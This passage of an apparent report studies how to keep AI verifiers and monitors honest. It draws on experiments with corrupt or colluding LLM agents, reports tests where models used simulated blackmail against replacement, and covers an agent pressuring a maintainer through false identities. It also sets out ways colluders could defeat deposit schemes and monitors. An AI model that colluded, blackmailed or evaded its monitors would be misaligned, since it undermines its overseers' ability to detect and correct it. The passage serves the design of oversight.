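| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the model, except for models that are corrupt nearly everywhere. The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this only loosely. Changing the government shifts their rates by up to 45 and 60 percentage points respectively, while switching between the two models under the same government shifts the rate by 18 to 65 points. With the Qwen models included, the rate under the socialist government ranges from 0 to 100 percent across models.

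Which institutions helped is also unclear. The federal government had an audit office and separate courts, yet Claude's rate was highest there. GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist government. There were so few runs that two or three different outcomes could change the order. S P and Kumaraguru say that simple safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but they list their planned tests of individual safeguards, such as a ban on money transfers, as not yet reported.

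An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looked for corruption in 28,112 transcript segments. (S P and Kumaraguru's project website gives the same rates but 42,263 segments.) To check the judge, at least three people rated each of 200 randomly chosen segments. They agreed with one another 82 percent of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Judged by the raters' majority view, 82 percent of the segments the judge flagged were corrupt, and it flagged 74 percent of all the corrupt segments.

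S P and Kumaraguru infer that the reported rates are, if anything, slightly too low. That follows for segments but not necessarily for whole runs, because one serious flag is enough to count a run as corrupt. The 180 runs in the table would average about 156 segments each, so even a low rate of false alarms could cause many runs to be wrongly counted as corrupt. The researchers limited this risk by counting only cases that the judge rated as serious with high confidence.

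The table combines several kinds of corruption, so it doesn't show how often agents bribed or threatened a verifier. A simulated treasury that favored an ally would count the same as one that bribed the audit office.

### AI agents that make threats

AI agents can also threaten people. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model read a fictional company's emails and discovered that the company planned to replace it or change strategy. Rivasseau recounts that models often acted against the company and sometimes resorted to simulated blackmail. The tests show that a model may use threats to protect its position or original goal, but they don't show how it would treat an inspector who was about to report it.

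In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a case that is closer to a threat against a verifier. An AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which code goes into a program. The maintainer refused its code. One refusal is weak evidence of how often this kind of pressure works, but false identities suit AI agents because an agent can write all the messages itself. A plant owner who wanted ten people to complain about an inspector would have to find ten people.

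We found no experiment in which someone threatens an AI verifier. The chief executive in Agrawal and colleagues' market threatened sellers, and Gupta and colleagues told their judges what would happen to the model under review. Gupta and colleagues' experiment could fill this gap with one changed sentence, telling the judge that a bad score would lead to its own shutdown.

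## Carrying the designs over to AI verifiers

A wage of 500 can keep a human verifier honest because the verifier wants the money, loses it if caught, and is a different person from the plant owner. Secret pay also requires that the owner can't find out what the verifier stands to lose. An AI verifier doesn't automatically meet any of these conditions.

### What a model could be paid in

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers three ways to understand an AI system's "preferences". These preferences may be whatever its training rewarded, a shorthand for choices consistent enough to predict, or an ideal of coherent behavior that strong systems will approach as they compete in markets.

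Reward in training is the closest thing an AI verifier has to a wage. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's actions and adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Suppose a verifier model earns 50 points per audit and loses them if a recheck exposes a false report, which happens one time in five. A false report then loses the verifier 10 points on average. By the same formula as for bribes, training will make false reports more common if each one brings more than 10 points from elsewhere, perhaps because the inspected agent helps with the verifier's next task.

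A developer can award or deduct points almost freely. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unlimited, so a penalty of 5,000 is as easy to set as one of 50, and limited liability is no longer a problem. They prove that with such rewards, a designer can get several agents to carry out any feasible plan if agents with different private information also hold different beliefs about one another. But the designer has to know what each type of agent believes and prefers, which is a demanding requirement when the agents are language models.

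Points also affect a model only during training. Once training ends, the model loses no points for filing a false report and can only act on what it learned earlier. The developer therefore has to penalize false reports during training, in practice audits that resemble real ones.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list other penalties that a principal could use:

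| What the principal takes away | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Negative points for a collusive act | Has no direct effect after training ends |
| Resources | Access to memory, tools or message channels | May also make honest work worse |
| Deployment | Exclusion from valuable work, for a time or for good | The operator can bring back a slightly altered copy |

Most of the evidence they describe is about the first row. In a study by Chica and colleagues, simple pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error colluded less as the penalty for above-average prices rose, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated collusion. Those algorithms adjusted their behavior after every reward, but deployed language models usually don't.

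Resources and continued deployment can motivate a model only if they help it pursue a goal it already has. A bribe for an AI verifier is therefore anything the inspected agent controls that would help the verifier do its task.

### Whether a model can lose anything

In 2016, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel to which it belonged. The fine was a credible threat because MAN couldn't escape it by becoming a different company overnight. Idowu and colleagues point out that an AI agent can more or less change its identity in this way. If a platform bans "Model A", its developer can change 1 percent of its parameters and return it as "Model A.1". A pension or bond likewise stops deterring misconduct if the operator can discard the model that forfeited it.

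Five kinds of human safeguards have proposed counterparts in AI systems: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Sealed bids become one-shot moves that other agents can't see, and staff rotation becomes a change of model version or partner. A platform could run whistleblower agents that earn a bounty for detecting collusion. Most of these proposals are untested, and Cahyono's experiments cast doubt on rotation.

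Idowu and colleagues raise several objections to their own list. Investigators may be unable to trace a collusive outcome to one agent or one part of its training. Agents may file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. A model may also have learned to collude without anything that corresponds to knowing that it is colluding, in which case it could not respond to a reward for confessing.

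A principal could avoid some of these problems by penalizing the company that runs the verifier. A company has money and a lasting identity, so the wages, bonds and fines from the earlier sections apply to it directly. Idowu and colleagues worry that this would punish companies for behavior they didn't program. But a regulator already holds an audit firm responsible for its employees' reports, and a company that expects penalties for false reports has a reason to test its model before using it. The inspected party could still try to bribe the company.

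### Deposits and anonymous reports

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses deposits to turn colluding AI agents, including agents that control robots, against each other. Its design resembles the traitor's contract for cloud providers but hides who the traitor is.

1. Each agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins the system.
2. An agent that wants to report a plan to collude puts down a second deposit of the same size from an anonymous address.
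3. It sends its evidence before the plan does any damage, using a *ring signature*, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without revealing who.
4. The manager watches the accused agents. If they act as the report predicted, the reporter receives their deposits. Otherwise the reporter loses its second deposit.

If *n* agents collude, the reporter gains (*n* − 1)*D*. Reporting beats colluding when this is at least as much as an agent would earn by colluding. The hardest case is two agents that take all the work between them. With *M* tasks that each bring a profit *u*, the deposit must satisfy

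*D* ≥ *Mu*/2.

In the main simulation, ten agents share 1,000 tasks that pay 100 each. If the tasks cost nothing to perform, the formula requires a deposit of 50,000, about seven times what an honest agent earned in the whole simulation. Liu and colleagues used a deposit of 1,000 and recommend at least 2,000, which they describe as consistent with their theory. The formula is deliberately cautious, but even if five colluders took all the work, the required deposit would be 5,000.

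The smaller deposits often prevented collusion anyway. With no deposit, all three language models always colluded. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 2,000. At the most random setting, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero for all three models.

These results don't fit the assumption that agents maximize their payoffs. The models faced the same deposits and rewards but stopped colluding at different points. When Liu and colleagues removed the reward for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at the highest deposits, where collusion should have been least attractive, and reached 53 percent at a deposit of 4,000. The models may have responded partly to the mention of penalties rather than to their size. Many of Cahyono's agents kept colluding even after the reward for it had stopped.

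Liu and colleagues also tried the design on two robot arms and a robot car. Without it, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for obstructing the other, and the car started an auction between the two arms. The models declared that they would not collude when the design was in place. But the researchers had given the models roles and objectives, such as collecting as many blocks as possible, so the experiment can't show that models seek payoffs without being told to.

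The design has weaknesses even if every agent is rational. Colluders can demand collateral from each other and keep it if someone reports. Collateral larger than (*n* − 1)*D* outweighs the reward for reporting. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes the reward is larger, but the colluders choose the collateral, so the design depends on the reporter's anonymity. Anonymity fails when only two agents collude, because the one that didn't report knows who did. In a larger group, a contract that destroyed everyone's collateral after any penalty would not need to identify the reporter.

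Larger deposits don't prevent false accusations either. Someone who falsely accuses four agents gains 4*D* if the manager believes the report and loses *D* if not. Lying is therefore profitable on average if the manager believes more than one such report in five, whatever the value of *D*. In the simulation, the manager rejected every false report, so false reporters always lost money.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design may work less well on irrational agents or on agents that coordinate strongly outside the system. It also requires an honest manager.

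### What a copy can reveal

Secrecy is harder to maintain if the briber can run a copy of the verifier. A plant owner can't rehearse a bribe on a human inspector, but an agent with access to the same AI could try thousands of offers and learn which ones work. The agent would also learn how strongly the verifier dislikes lying, which the earlier models treated as private.

A briber's copy of a verifier would not contain secrets that the principal adds later, such as a reward drawn at random for each verifier and put in its private instructions. The secret wage lottery could therefore still work, provided the verifier responds to the reward and can't prove to the briber what its instructions are.

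The principal can also test the verifier with fake bribe offers. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a designer could use a model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested to discipline its behavior. This works only if the tests are realistic enough that the verifier can't tell them from real offers. If one offer in five comes from the principal, the verifier then faces at least a 0.2 probability of detection whenever it accepts a bribe. The New York contractors faced a similar risk, since the person they offered money to might have been an undercover officer.

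### Using one AI to correct another

Bergemann and colleagues also study agents whose preferences differ from the human's by an unknown amount, which they call a *bias*. Suppose two AI systems each control the temperature of a chemical process. The right temperature on a given day is between 0 and 1. Both systems know it, but the first prefers to run 0.3 too hot and the second 0.3 too cold. The human doesn't know the right temperature or the size of the biases, but does know that the biases are equal and opposite.

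The human can make each system's reward depend on the difference between the two temperatures. The size of that difference reveals the biases, and the reward pushes each system back by the corresponding amount. Both systems can predict the result, so this happens in a single step. In equilibrium, each is off by 0.3η, where the human chooses η. With η = 0.1, the errors fall from 0.3 to 0.03.

The biases don't have to be exactly opposite, but the human must know how one falls as the other rises. Under the rewards in the example, two systems that both prefer to run 0.3 too hot would choose the same temperature, so no difference would reveal the bias and the whole error would remain. Two copies of one model could easily share a bias. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when nobody knows how the biases are related.

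Their other design uses a weak AI to monitor a strong one. The strong AI knows the right temperature. The monitor doesn't, but it can see the strong AI's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor may have a bias of its own. The human can give it one of three powers:

- **Approval.** It either lets the strong AI choose freely or imposes a fixed temperature of 0.5.
- **Permissions.** It decides which temperatures the strong AI may choose, for example by setting a maximum.
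- **Rewards.** It sets the strong AI's reward for each temperature.

Suppose the monitor prefers a temperature 0.1 too high. The table shows the human's average loss, measured as the square of the temperature error. A fixed temperature of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.083.

| Monitor's power | Strong AI has no bias | Strong AI runs 0.3 too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
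| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

More power lets the monitor correct a larger bias but also impose its own bias. In this example, approval is best if fewer than about 9 percent of strong AIs have the bias, and control over rewards is best above about 12 percent.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the human can do better by limiting which rewards the monitor can choose. The monitor reports the strong AI's bias, and the reward cancels exactly the reported bias. A monitor that prefers the temperature 0.1 too high would want to report a bias of 0.2 instead of 0.3. To prevent this, the reward also makes an extreme temperature, such as 1.8, attractive to a strong AI whose bias the monitor has understated. Understating the bias by 0.1 would then send the process to 1.8 about one day in ten, and the monitor prefers an unbiased temperature to that. It therefore reports the true bias, and the human gets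 the right temperature every day. The human needs to know only a limit on the monitor's bias.

The proof assumes that the monitor observes the strong AI's bias perfectly. If the monitor makes an honest mistake and underestimates the bias by 0.1, the strong AI still chooses 1.8 one day in ten. The human's average loss is then about 0.081, hardly better than keeping the temperature at 0.5. Squared error may also greatly understate the damage from an overheated reactor.

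The model also leaves out side contracts, in which the strong AI rewards the monitor for a particular report. A bribe that only made the monitor prefer a hotter process would fail if the human had allowed for a bias that large.

### Copies are not separate witnesses

A principal might send several AI verifiers and go by the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had given it.

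The models often made mistakes on the same items. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *n* judges is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. On the first dataset, ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

| Dataset | Independent votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
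|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the judges' errors on the first dataset had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

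A principal can't just use the best judge, because identifying it requires knowing the correct answers. People disagreed on many of the items, so some "errors" may have been reasonable minority views. Nobody tried to bribe or mislead the judges, but a panel whose members share weaknesses is probably easier to fool, since one misleading document may work on most of them.

Copies also undermine Kofman and Lawarrée's prisoner's dilemma, because two copies that always make the same choice never expose each other. With the payoffs from the plant example, a model that treated its own choice as evidence of what its copy would choose would do better by lying if it expected their choices to match more than about 58 percent of the time.

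Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an AI audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- **Principal.** Who controls and pays the auditor? Self-review scores 0, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party scores 3.
- **Substrate.** How much technology do the auditor and the audited system share? The same model with the same tools scores 0.
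- **Evidence.** Who could have altered the records? The audited system's own account scores 0, and records from secure hardware that proves which program produced them score 3.

The lowest score becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it runs the same model as the system it audits. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate score can't exceed 1.

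They illustrate the grades with an AI agent that checks invoices. The table gives the estimated chance that an audit finds and reports a fault the agent missed, both as an average over four kinds of fault and for the kind the audit handles worst. The faults include a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and secret coordination between the agent and its auditor.

| Audit | Grade | Average | Worst case |
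|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, secure records | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology, secure records | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

In the first row, the second AI catches about 10 percent of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 60 percent of those it catches. That gives 5.9 percent for the two kinds of fault that such an audit can detect, and zero for the other two. Bribing or threatening the team would lower the 60 percent.

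Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these rates instead of measuring them, so the table shows what their model implies, not how real audits perform. They assume that when an auditor comes from the same family as the audited system, 90 percent of its misses have a cause the two share. If each such auditor misses 10 percent of faults, at least 9 percent of faults will escape all of them, however many are used. In the plant example, where the two inspectors' errors were independent, 1 percent of faults escaped both.

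Using a different company's model helps less than it might seem. From Kohli's result, Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that up to 46 percent of misses could have shared causes even across seven model families, compared with the 0.5 to 5 percent that an industrial safety standard expects for diverse electronic systems. They therefore recommend that ordinary programs, not just more models, make the most important checks. A program that compares an invoice with an order doesn't follow hidden instructions in a supplier's note, though it can check only what its author thought of.

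Secure records resemble hard evidence, but they can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A secure signature on one of those readings would prove only that nobody had altered the part it covered, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.
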